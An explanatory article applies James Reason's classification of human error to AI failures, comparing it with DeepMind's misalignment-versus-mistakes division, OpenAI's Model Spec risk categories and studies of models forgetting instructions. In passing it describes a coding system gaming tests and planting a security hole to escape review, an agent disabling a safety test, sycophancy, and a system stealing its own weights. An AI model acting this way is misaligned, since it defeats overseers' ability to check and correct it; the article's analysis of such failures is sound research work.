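# Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations: James Reason's classification of human error applied to AI failures

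## What are slips, lapses, mistakes and violations?

James Reason (1938–2025) was a British psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied how people come to do things they did not mean to do. Between the 1970s and the 1990s he developed a classification that divides unsafe human acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Roughly, a slip or lapse is an error in carrying out a good plan, a mistake is a bad plan, and a violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. Researchers who study errors in hospitals still use this classification.

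Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events* that the types of error have different underlying mechanisms and call for different ways of managing the risk. For example, a reminder can help a nurse who forgot a dose, but not a doctor who never learned that the dose needed changing.

Some people who study AI failures use a coarser scheme than Reason's. In 2025 Google DeepMind divided the harms that come from an AI system's own conduct into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system did not know that its output would be harmful. Some failures don't fit easily into either category. For example, a system can have stored the relevant fact, or been given the relevant instruction, and still act as if it had neither. Reason's research on error began with failures of this kind in people, who make them every day.

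### The sorting questions

An error, in Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes, is a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that does not bring about what the person intended, when chance is not to blame. The definition starts from what the person wanted, and so does the classification. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), sorts acts with a series of questions:

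1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If they did not, the person made a slip or a lapse.
3. Did the actions achieve what the person wanted? If they went as planned and still failed, the plan was inadequate, and the error is probably a mistake.

The book's next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, provides the basis for a fourth question, whether the person broke a rule on purpose. This question doesn't follow from the first three, which build on each other. A driver who speeds home and arrives safely intended to act, acted as planned and got what he wanted. The first three questions therefore reveal no error, but he still broke the speed limit.

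Reason added the fourth question late. In his memoir *From little slips to big disasters*, he says the 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed him it was needed. In his reading, the people who planned the test at the reactor made mistakes, an operator made a slip by letting the power fall below the required level, and the operators then deliberately broke operating procedures to finish the test. None of them wanted an explosion. He therefore defines a violation as a deliberate but usually non-malevolent deviation from safety rules and procedures. The person intends to break the rules but not to cause harm. Someone who also intends the harm commits sabotage, which Reason mostly leaves out of his book. His 1995 paper also separates errors from violations by cause, attributing errors to problems with handling information and violations to problems with motivation. The questions apply to single acts,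 so one accident can include nearly every type.

Reason illustrates slips, lapses and mistakes with short examples from medicine. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who means to give a dose on time but forgets, and gives it late, has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble but applies the wrong formula has made what Reason calls a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment, because he or she does not know that kidney disease calls for one, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

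The classification depends on the person's state of mind, which the examples are too short to describe, so the reader has to assume it. If the nurse had deliberately delayed the dose to finish her round sooner, against the ward's rules, the delay would be a violation instead of a lapse, even though the patient would get the same drug at the same late hour.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

Reason took the split between slips and mistakes partly from Donald Norman, an American psychologist. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He deliberately left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems, which Reason calls mistakes. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, also credits Norman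 with separating slips from lapses. A slip is an error in a physical action, such as typing the wrong number, while a lapse happens inside the head and is typically a failure of memory.

The terms "rule-based" and "knowledge-based" come from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. According to the blog essay *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had designed a nuclear reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, Rasmussen (1983) distinguished three levels at which a trained person works.

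- At the **skill-based** level the person forms an intention and the rest runs off smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. People generally cannot describe how they do it.
- At the **rule-based** level the person recognises a familiar kind of situation and follows a stored rule, which may come from experience, from somebody's instruction or from something like a recipe. People can generally state the rule.
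- At the **knowledge-based** level there is no rule for the situation. The person has to make the goal explicit and work out a plan from an understanding of how the system behaves, testing it in thought or by trial and error.

Panko describes a 1974 study in which Rasmussen and Jensen watched very experienced electricians find faults. Much of the time the electricians used practised skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When those were not enough, they used rules, such as checking first that the device had power. When the rules were not enough either, they reasoned from what they knew about the device and about electronics.

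Reason fits his error types onto these levels. Slips and lapses happen during routine tasks in familiar surroundings, when people know what they are doing. Rule-based mistakes happen when people think they know what they are doing, and Reason lists three forms. A person can misapply a good rule, like the family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. A person can apply a bad rule, like the technician who rewired a signal box before the rail disaster at Clapham in London and habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or a person can fail to apply a good rule. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where people know they are unsure what they are doing.

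However, they may be slow to notice that the situation is new. During the serious accident at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island in 1979, operators kept looking for a rule when they needed to reason about the reactor. Rasmussen quotes their testimony. One said that he had read a gauge in light of the emergency procedure, and that the procedure covered only the faults the designers had foreseen. Another said that the crew were still trying to decide which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

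The types are more than labels, because people notice some types of error more often than others. Reason, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and lapses, since it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been. Panko reports a study by Allwood (1984) that partly supports this. Allwood followed students as they solved mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation. The students caught 83 per cent of these unprompted, compared with 48 per cent of their errors in choosing a method and 25 per cent of their errors in higher-level mathematical thinking.

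Skipped steps are an exception to this pattern. They made up only 9 per cent of the errors, but the students caught none of them, so they accounted for 29 per cent of the errors left at the end. A lapse usually appears as a skipped step, which, unlike a wrong action, leaves nothing on the page to look at. The sample is small (about 30 of the 327 errors), and some students may have skipped a step because they did not know it belonged there. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that lapses are as easy to notice as slips.

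### How memory fails

"Forgetting" covers several different failures, and Reason separates them by the stage at which the information gets lost.

At the **input** stage, a person doesn't take in information properly because their attention is elsewhere. People forget a stranger's name seconds after an introduction because they are also taking in a face, a voice and a job, and they make no effort to remember the name. People can also fail to register their own routine actions, so someone in the shower may be unable to say whether he has washed his hair because he was thinking about something else.

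At the **storage** stage, information that a person has taken in decays or is disrupted by other material before they need it. Reason puts forgotten intentions here. People rarely act on an intention at once, so they have to remember it until the right time and place. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and Reason considers it particularly unreliable. The loss is usually partial. For example, someone stands in front of an open refrigerator with no idea what he came for, or comes home satisfied with his errands and finds the letter he meant to post still in the hall.

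When memory fails at the **retrieval** stage, the information is stored but the person cannot recall it when they try. The standard example is a name on the tip of the tongue. We can be confident that the memory survived because the name comes back later. In Reason's studies, this happened in three ways, about equally often: at the end of a deliberate search, unprompted during a routine chore, or when the person came across the word elsewhere, such as in a television programme.

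The distinction between storage and retrieval failures is not always clear. The man who finds his letter in the hall knows at once that he had meant to post it, so he still had the intention but failed to recall it when he passed the postbox. Reason says that an intention seldom vanishes without trace. Many of the errors he classifies as storage failures could equally be classified as failures to retrieve something at the right time without a cue.

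Memory failure is only one cause of omitted steps. A person may leave a step out when forming the plan, forget the intention before acting on it, drop the step while acting, or fail to notice the omission when checking progress. Reason argues that omissions should be the most common kind of error because they can arise in so many ways, and he says that they are.

### Strong habits and the Welsh bus

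Reason traced his interest in the subject to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he was making tea, the cat came in demanding food, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the slip was quite orderly. He was carrying out two familiar routines in the same kitchen, both called for a spoon and a container, and he had performed an intact step from one routine as part of the other.

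From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, Reason and his colleagues asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded slips. About 40 per cent were what he named strong habit intrusions: the person sets out to do one thing but carries out a well-organised sequence that belongs to another, usually one they do often and have done recently in similar surroundings. Smaller groups were place-losing errors, in which people left out or repeated a step, often after an interruption, and interference errors, in which they mixed two routines. The 40 per cent is a share of only the slips people noticed and wrote down. Norman points out that when someone forgets both an action and the intention behind it, little remains to reveal the error, so diaries probably undercount forgetting.

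Norman calls the same phenomenon a capture error and offers a mechanism for it. He supposes that a habit such as driving home consists of many schemas, small units of stored know-how that each fire under the right conditions. This usually works well enough that a driver can talk to a passenger all the way home. To stop at the fish shop, which is on nearly the same route, the driver needs an extra schema that fires at the one turning where the routes part. If that schema is too weakly active at the turning, the usual sequence continues and he drives home without stopping at the shop. Reason gives more weight to attention. He argues that some attention always goes into holding back habits that don't suit the present plan, and that this restraint fails when a worry or distraction takes up too much attention.

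The result is usually a joke or a wasted trip. But in the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a country route he normally drove in a single-decker, and tried to pass under a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. At the inquest the driver said, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a ..."

Reason's brief account of the crash does not record whether anyone asked the driver what he had known when he set out. But it is hard to believe that he took out a double-decker without knowing what it was. If a colleague had asked him at the last stop before the bridge, he would surely have given the right answer. On this reading, he had the knowledge but was not using it when he made the turn. The junior doctor in the medical examples is different, because the doctor had never learned the relevant fact and could not have given it even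 if a colleague had asked.

A nurse interviewed for the study *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital* described a similar error. Her patient had been on co-codamol, a painkiller containing codeine and paracetamol, since he arrived, and a doctor had just changed the prescription to codeine alone. The nurse, who had more than five years' experience, said she had seen the word codeine but was busy, thought of what he had always had, and gave him co-codamol. The researchers class this as a slip. Of the errors they could classify, sixteen were slips or lapses, five were mistakes and one was a violation, though nurses may admit absent-mindedness to an interviewer more readily than breaking rules.

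In both cases, something local had changed and a familiar routine needed adjusting, which is one of the situations in which Reason expects strong habits to intrude. He classes these intrusions as failures of attention, so the bus crash is a slip in his terms, although most people would say that the driver forgot what he was driving. Some writers also use "lapse" for failures of attention.

### Where the types run together

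Reason's text leaves two boundaries unclear, and both matter when someone has a rule and does not follow it.

The line between lapses and rule-based mistakes can be hard to draw. Reason lists "failing to apply a good rule" as a rule-based mistake, but a person who knows a rule and doesn't apply it may simply have forgotten it, which sounds like a lapse. He gives examples of the other two forms of rule-based mistake but not of this one. His second question suggests a way to divide the cases. If a doctor writes the standard dose because it never occurred to her, while deciding on the treatment, that the kidney rule applied to this patient, her plan was faulty and she made a mistake. If she had decided to reduce the dose but then wrote the usual figure, her plan was sound and she made a slip or a lapse. The prescription is the same in both cases, and even the doctor may not remember which one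 happened.

Reason says that failing to comply with a standard operating procedure can be both an error and a violation. People who break a rule because the job seems to demand it generally believe that nothing bad will happen, and that belief can be a mistake. He includes the Chernobyl operators in this group. They switched off safety systems on purpose and apparently did not understand the physics that made this so dangerous.

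One of Reason's examples of a violation fits the definition poorly. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and poisonous gas overcomes him. His colleague has been trained for this and knows he should stay out and radio for help, but he jumps in after his friend and collapses too. Reason says this has happened a number of times, with deaths. He lists it as a violation, yet he also says the second man obeys a primitive impulse. A man who acts on impulse may never have weighed the rule and decided against it, so he may be closer to the bus driver than to someone who cuts a corner to save time.

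Other researchers meet the same difficulty. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* sorts real cases by Reason's types and places some errors under more than one. Rasmussen says the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance is not quite distinct, because it shifts with a person's training and attention. Panko doubts that anyone can tell rule-based from knowledge-based errors by looking only at the finished work, since Rasmussen and Jensen drew their distinction while watching people do the job. The types are still useful, but an investigator who applies them needs evidence about what the person planned and had in mind, which the outcome alone seldom provides.

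### Terms for AI systems

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its **weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves unchanged. Whatever the model has learned about kidney disease or low bridges is spread across the weights, so nobody can simply look up a fact in them.

The **context window** is the text the model can take into account at one time. It may hold the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user supplied, and the model's earlier output. The information in an answer can come from the weights, the context window or both.

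An **AI agent** is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and runs repeatedly so that it can take many steps towards a goal and see the result of each. A long task can produce more text than the context window holds. Many agents handle this by **compaction**, in which the software replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary that the model often writes. If the summary leaves out an instruction that the user gave at the start, the agent continues without that instruction in its context window.

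## Where do AI developers draw the line between misalignment and mistakes?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its division of AI harms in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper about building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses on AI systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and mainly on harm to humanity as a whole. But Shah, Irpan and colleagues say the division applies to harms from AI in general, so it is fair to try it on something as small as one bad prescription.

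"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" names four areas of risk: misuse, structural risks, misalignment and mistakes. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI system to do harm that its developer did not intend, such as helping with a cyberattack. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any single one of them would not have prevented the harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might, for example, give confident answers that survive human checking although it knows they are false. In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm, and a short sequence of its outputs causes the harm directly. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads the line until it burns out and the power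 fails.

### What it means for a system to know

The line between misalignment and AI mistakes therefore depends on what the system knew. Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "know" very broadly and chose the short definition for simplicity. Later in the paper, they give a fuller definition that uses reasons instead of knowledge.

Under the fuller definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for **intrinsic reasons** that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. It is enough that researchers could train a probe to predict the factor, even if the system cannot put it into words. A probe is a classifier that predicts whether some piece of information is present in a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes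 while it processes a text.

An **extrinsic reason** comes from the system's surroundings. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. Shah and colleagues count the joke as an AI mistake because the harm depends on a fact the system did not have. The neglected power line seems to be the same sort of case. Shah and colleagues also mention hospitals, where staff often share key information in conversation, so a system that can read only the digital records can make a poor decision.

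Shah and colleagues' examples show how much the fuller definition of misalignment covers. One is a lending system that rejects too many applicants from minority groups because some part of it responds to their minority status. Another is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an experiment they cite, users asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked it, and the model agreed with them 80 per cent of the time. Neither system needs a hidden aim, or any awareness of what it is doing, to count as misaligned. In a third example, training rewards a stock-trading system for making money and penalises it only when someone catches it insider trading. The system may come to "honestly believe" that it acted legitimately, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent trade.

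### One prescription under both definitions

Suppose a patient tells a model that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what would help her sore back. The model recommends ibuprofen. She takes it and starts to bleed. When someone asks the same model in a new session whether the two drugs are safe together, it correctly answers that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

The short definition does not clearly classify this case. The model had the fact about the drugs, and the patient had told it about the warfarin, but nothing in the story indicates that the interaction played any part in producing the answer. In ordinary English, knowing a fact seems to be different from acting knowingly. Nobody would say that the driver in the Welsh bus crash knowingly drove a double-decker at a low bridge, although he surely knew what he was driving. By that standard the model did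 not knowingly cause the bleeding, so the case isn't misalignment. It does not clearly meet the definition of an AI mistake either, because that definition requires that the system "did not know" its output would do harm, and the model could have described the danger correctly if the patient had asked.

Under the fuller definition, the bad advice is more clearly misalignment, even though the model had no goal of its own and hid nothing. The answer was harmful because the drugs interact. The model could state that interaction, and the patient's prescription was in the context window, so the system already had everything needed to predict the harm. That was not true of the joke at the funeral.

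Several passages support this reading. Shah and colleagues say that what a system knows includes "all information contained in the system", even heuristics that it learned in training and cannot explain. They compare these to a person's unconscious biases. They also class it as an AI mistake when a system designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties, because the reason for the harm lies in the environment. In the ibuprofen case, the reason for the harm does not lie in the environment.

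A probe works on the activations from a particular run of the model. If the interaction shows up in those activations only when somebody asks about it, a probe applied while the model was recommending ibuprofen would find nothing, and one could argue that the model was in no position to predict the harm. However, Shah and colleagues require only that the system could predict the factor in principle.

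The case would still count as misalignment if the model recommended ibuprofen because it is the usual suggestion for a sore back. The interaction would then explain why the answer was harmful, but not why the model gave it. However, the tendency to give the usual suggestion is also part of the system, and the designers would not endorse it for this patient.

The best argument for calling it an AI mistake is that the paper attributes AI mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information". The model had the information, but it may have lacked the ability to recall a fact that no one mentioned, which is arguably a missing capability. On balance the text favours misalignment, but Shah and colleagues probably did not write the definition with cases like this in mind.

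The same problem arises with something a user said. Suppose the user in the earlier example mentioned the funeral at the start of a long conversation, and the model makes the joke an hour later. If the mention is still in the context window, the harm has an intrinsic reason and the joke looks like misalignment. If compaction left the mention out of the summary, the system no longer has the information, and the same joke is an AI mistake again.

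One of the paper's examples is also hard to classify. Shah and colleagues illustrate AI mistakes with a system that failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Most language models would probably say, if asked, that people should not eat glue. If a probe could find that knowledge in the system, this standard example of an AI mistake would arguably be misalignment under the fuller definition.

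The definition may even cover plain ignorance. Shah and colleagues list incorrect inputs to training, including training data, as one of two broad kinds of intrinsic reason. The other is flawed cognition, such as a harmful belief or goal. If a model learned the wrong dose of a drug from a faulty web page, its advice would do harm because of incorrect training data. On a literal reading, the model would be misaligned, although most people would say that it simply had its facts wrong. Shah and colleagues could reply that the model had no way to predict that its own belief was false. That seems a sensible answer, but it means that a factor isn't intrinsic just because it was present in training.

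### Do the remedies fit?

Shah and colleagues have a reasonable defence against much of this. They say the four areas are "not a categorization", since one scenario can belong to several areas and some may belong to none. The commentary *On Google's Safety Plan* also notes that Google does not claim its list is exhaustive or exclusive. The areas are meant to group harms that call for similar countermeasures. When a scenario mixes two areas, Shah and colleagues suggest using the countermeasures from both. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

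An unclear boundary does little harm to a classification like this, as long as the remedies for one category or the other suit the cases near it. One way to check is to ask what each set of remedies would do for the patient on warfarin.

The main remedy for AI mistakes is to make AI systems more capable, since Shah and colleagues trace these mistakes to missing capability or information. Where that does not give enough assurance, they propose three others:

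- Keep AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a shield, a separate system that verifies that each action is safe before it takes effect. One AI system for cooling data centres used a shield to stay within safe operating limits.
- Deploy the system in stages, with higher stakes each time, as developers of self-driving cars do.

More information might not help the patient, because the model already had the relevant fact. A more capable model may use what it has learned more reliably, but aiming for more capability gives a developer little idea of what to work on. A shield is more promising. Software that checks each recommendation against a list of dangerous drug combinations would catch the ibuprofen whether the model had never learned about the interaction or had learned about it but not used it.

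For misalignment, Shah and colleagues rely on oversight and security. Their approach to oversight is based on the principle of **informed oversight**, which holds that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and were always right to endorse it. An overseer might ask the system to describe the main side effects of its plan, or set a second copy of the model to look for flaws. Developers would then use the findings to train the system, concentrating on the kinds of input where it fails. The security measures treat the system as an untrusted insider, so developers restrict its access, log and monitor its actions, and run it in a closed environment.

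Oversight suits the warfarin case quite well. An overseer who asks about the plan's side effects may get the answer at once, since the model has no reason to hide it, whereas a deceptive system might lie. However, a general question might bring out only ibuprofen's usual side effects, and someone has to ask before the patient takes the drug.

Monitoring is less certain to work. Shah and colleagues want a monitor that uses little compute to pass suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one. They expect the model's uncertainty to help identify these cases, but a model that has overlooked an interaction may show no uncertainty.

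Most of the security measures help little in this case, because the model is not trying to get around anything. Limits on access are an exception. If only a pharmacist can release the drug, the patient has some protection whatever went wrong inside the model.

The useful remedies thus come from both lists, which is consistent with the advice to combine areas. The warfarin case is a single error that the two definitions classify differently, unlike the mixture in the paper, where a machine and a criminal each contribute something. Neither diagnosis describes the error well, because the account of AI mistakes assumes that something was missing, and much of the defence against misalignment is designed for a system that works against its overseers. To fix this model, a developer would need to know why a fact it had stored did not affect its answer.

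### The claim about safety engineering

Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of the rest of their paper. They argue that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk and should be "similarly effective for averting AI mistakes as for human mistakes". They note that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. They add that where attackers are a danger, defences built to stop them should also be enough to stop an accident.

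They do see two settings in which an AI mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use. The other is the military, where competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks.

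The claim is an argument by analogy, and it is mostly about catastrophes. It is less reassuring about everyday harm, since nurses still sometimes give patients the wrong drug even though hospitals have safety procedures.

The claim is also in some tension with the fuller definition. Safety engineers have much experience with people who know what to do and fail to do it, and they use checklists and reminders to prevent such failures. If an AI failure of this kind counts as misalignment, the claim about AI mistakes does not cover it, even though the argument behind the claim, that no adversary is involved, still applies. The short definition has less of this problem, because it leaves room to say that the model did not act knowingly.

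### Whose intention counts

Reason judges an act by what the person who did it intended, whereas Shah and colleagues judge an output by what the developer intended. The two standards often give the same result, but they differ in some important cases.

Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In their example, developers reward a coding system for the number of its proposed changes that go into use, and the system learns to pursue that number instead of good code. It writes tests that are easy to pass, and once it has more freedom it plants a security hole to deploy further changes without review. This system makes no error by Reason's first three questions, because it acts as it planned and achieves its goal. The failure is apparent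 only from the additional question of whether it deliberately broke rules.

Some slips in Reason's sense fall outside both of DeepMind's definitions, which require harm. If a model works out the right dose and then writes a different one, Reason would call it a slip even if a pharmacist noticed and no one was harmed.

Violations cause a different problem. An AI agent might break a rule on purpose without expecting harm, as the operators at Chernobyl did. The result would count as an AI mistake under the short definition, which depends on whether the agent knew about the harm, not on whether it knew it was breaking a rule.

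DeepMind's standard has a practical advantage because developers can say what they intended, while it is often unclear whether a model had any plan beyond what it wrote out. But DeepMind's definitions also depend on what the model knew, which can be as hard to establish as whether it had a plan.

The table below applies both definitions to Reason's types, in cases where the act causes harm that the developer did not intend. The entries are interpretations of the text, and Shah and colleagues might dispute some of them.

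| Reason's type | An AI example | Short definition ("knowingly") | Fuller definition (intrinsic reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A model works out the right dose, then writes ten times as much | Probably an AI mistake | Probably misalignment, since the right dose is in the model's own working |
| Lapse | An agent deletes files without asking, although the user told it at the start to ask first | Unclear | Misalignment if the instruction is still in the context window; an AI mistake if compaction removed it |
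| Rule-based mistake | A model that can state the dosing rule for kidney disease plans a standard dose for a patient who has it | Unclear | Probably misalignment |
| Knowledge-based mistake | A model designs a new compound and has no information that would reveal its dangers | AI mistake | AI mistake |
| Violation | An agent turns off a safety test to finish sooner, against its instructions, and expects no harm | An AI mistake as far as the harm goes | Misalignment, since the tendency to break the rule is in the system |
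| Sabotage | A system plants a fault in order to damage a company | Misalignment | Misalignment |

The fuller definition counts most of Reason's types as misalignment. It groups a model that writes the wrong number with one that plants a fault on purpose, though the two have little in common except that the relevant information was in the system. The short definition separates these cases, but it leaves unclear whether a lapse, or a failure to apply a rule the model knew, counts as misalignment.

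### How others divide the ground

Google DeepMind does not seem to have replaced these definitions. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper was still the best place to read their team's overall vision. The name of the third area has varied, however. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the paper used "accidents", which implies nothing about what the system knew.

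OpenAI draws the line elsewhere. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists three categories of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. An assistant has a misaligned goal if it pursues the wrong objective for any reason, including a misunderstanding. If a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, OpenAI counts that as a misaligned goal. Under DeepMind's short definition, it would probably be an AI mistake, since the assistant thought it was doing what the user wanted. In an execution error, the assistant understands the task but gets it wrong, such as by giving an incorrect medication dosage.

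The ibuprofen recommendation would therefore be an execution error, whatever information the model had. To address these errors, OpenAI recommends, among other things, limiting side effects, avoiding factual and reasoning errors, and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's distinction is closer to Reason's distinction between a bad plan and a good plan badly carried out, but it isn't the same. Suppose a doctor understands that the task is to treat an infection but chooses the wrong drug through ignorance. Reason would classify this as a knowledge-based mistake, while OpenAI would classify the same error by an assistant as an execution error.

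The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* approves of the three categories but suggests dividing misaligned goals further, according to why the model is trying to do the wrong thing. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and the list of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the risk categories.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. A system is reliable to the extent that it functions as its developer or user intended. Reliability problems include hallucinations (false or fabricated information), reasoning errors, misleading medical advice, and failures of short-term working memory in AI agents. The report places misalignment under loss of control and defines it as having goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

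In that scheme, the advice to take ibuprofen can be classed as a reliability problem without working out what the model knew. But a model that never learned about the interaction then falls into the same group as one that could have explained it, though the two may need different fixes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of the medical questions they were asked. We cannot tell from that percentage how often the models lacked the relevant facts and how often they had them but did not use them.

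## Do AI systems forget instructions they were given?

When someone asks a language model "Where did I leave the charger?", the question points to the part of the conversation that holds the answer. But when a model has been told to end every reply with a postscript, nobody repeats the instruction each time, so the model has to add the postscript without a reminder after writing about something else.

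The task requires prospective memory, which psychologists have long distinguished from recalling the past on request. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) and several other 2026 papers apply the term to language models. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adopts four stages from research on people: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating it at the right moment, and executing it.

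A failure at any stage can produce the same result, as with the omitted steps that Reason studied. With a language model, researchers can at least check whether the instruction was still in the context window, but that doesn't tell them whether the model had anything like an intention to follow it.

### Format rules with extra work

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested whether models drop a simple rule when they have more to do. The rules came from IFEval, a public set of instructions that a short program can check, such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Mittal tested OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 15 types of rule, with six prompts for each type.

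Each prompt already contained a small task, such as writing an article about conflict in sports teams in all capitals. Mittal then appended a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five school maths problems. Across three runs and several conditions, the experiment used over 8,000 prompts.

The measure of forgetting is a subtraction. If CR is the compliance rate, the percentage of answers that pass the check, then

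forgetting = CR(original prompt) − CR(original prompt with added task)

When the added task was to summarise a news article, compliance for o4-mini fell from 86.1 to 77.5 per cent, a forgetting score of 8.6 points. DeepSeek fell from 89.3 to 78.9, a score of 10.4. Llama fell from 88.9 to 86.8, a difference of 2.1 points, which is too small to rule out chance. The models already broke the rules 11 to 14 per cent of the time without an added task, so the score includes only the failures beyond that.

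Mittal summarises the drops as 2 to 21 per cent, although the main results range from 1.1 to 19.5 points. The average drop was largest with five maths problems, where every model lost at least 17 points. Forgetting did not always increase with the number of problems, since DeepSeek kept the rule in 78.5 per cent of answers with one maths problem and 84.4 per cent with three.

The type of rule mattered a lot. With one maths problem added, compliance with rules about the closing words fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell, except for an 11-point drop for DeepSeek on commas. Mittal suggests that this is because a ban applies at every word, so the model has constant opportunities to follow it, whereas a rule about the ending applies only once, hundreds of words after the instruction. The individual figures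 are rough because each type had only six prompts, so one prompt that goes from success to failure in all three runs moves the result by 17 points.

### What counted as forgetting

Mittal also read all 187 answers in which a model got the added task right but broke a rule it had followed when the task wasn't there. Some of these failures don't look much like forgetting.

In one prompt, the user asked for a summary of a news story and a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!", with no words after it. The o4-mini model ended its song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checking program failed the answer because text followed "Peace!", although the user had asked for the song to end that way and the answer also had to include the summary. In another prompt, the user asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points. The same model gave three, then used dashes to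 set out its working for a maths problem in the same prompt, and the program counted seven bullets.

In both cases the model applied the rule, but only to one part of the answer. If that is an error, it is about what the rule covers, which makes it a mistake in Reason's sense. Such cases may be common. Of the 187 answers, 169 fall into the four largest categories of failure, where the model typically followed the rule in one part of the answer and broke it in another.

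Other examples are better evidence of a model following a rule and then failing to keep to it. DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as the user had asked, and then put two commas in its arithmetic. Llama had to answer entirely in capitals and did so for 95 per cent of the letters, but twice wrote "Binnacle", the housing of a ship's compass, in mixed case. Llama's error resembles Reason's strong habit intrusions, where a familiar routine displaces an unusual plan, so it is probably closer to a slip than a lapse.

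The rule was in the context window throughout, so these failures cannot come from missing text. Mittal proposes that the added task comes to dominate the model's internal activations, so the rule has less influence on the next word. The experiment measured only outputs, so this remains a hypothesis.

### How much the reminder helped

A different prompt format seemed to solve most of the problem. Mittal put the rule first, under a heading that marked it as important, and ended the prompt with a sentence telling the model to remember all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for every model and every added task, which was higher than the same models had reached with no added task.

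However, the new format also left out the original task. A model that before had to write an article and answer a trivia question, all in capitals, now had only the trivia question, so there was no second part of the answer in which it could drop the rule. With one maths problem, answers averaged 317 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of 624. Mittal acknowledges that the reminder format changed several things at once and did not test them separately.

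A smaller experiment by Mittal better isolates the effect of the closing reminder. It combined up to five rules in one prompt and ran each combination with and without the reminder. The reminder raised the rate at which models satisfied every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. It lowered compliance in some combinations, though each had only ten prompts. The reminder alone therefore probably accounts for a small part of the recovery.

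Adding a format rule to a prompt also lowered accuracy on a single maths problem by between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model. Mittal's larger figure, a fall from 93 to 27 per cent for o4-mini, compares one problem without a format rule to three problems with a format rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

### Facts that matter later

In Mittal's prompts, the user states the rule outright. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a fact becomes important later and nobody has asked the model to watch for it. In one scenario, a user mentions that her cello is in the boot of the taxi. The conversation moves on, and when she later says she has arrived, a good assistant would remind her about the cello.

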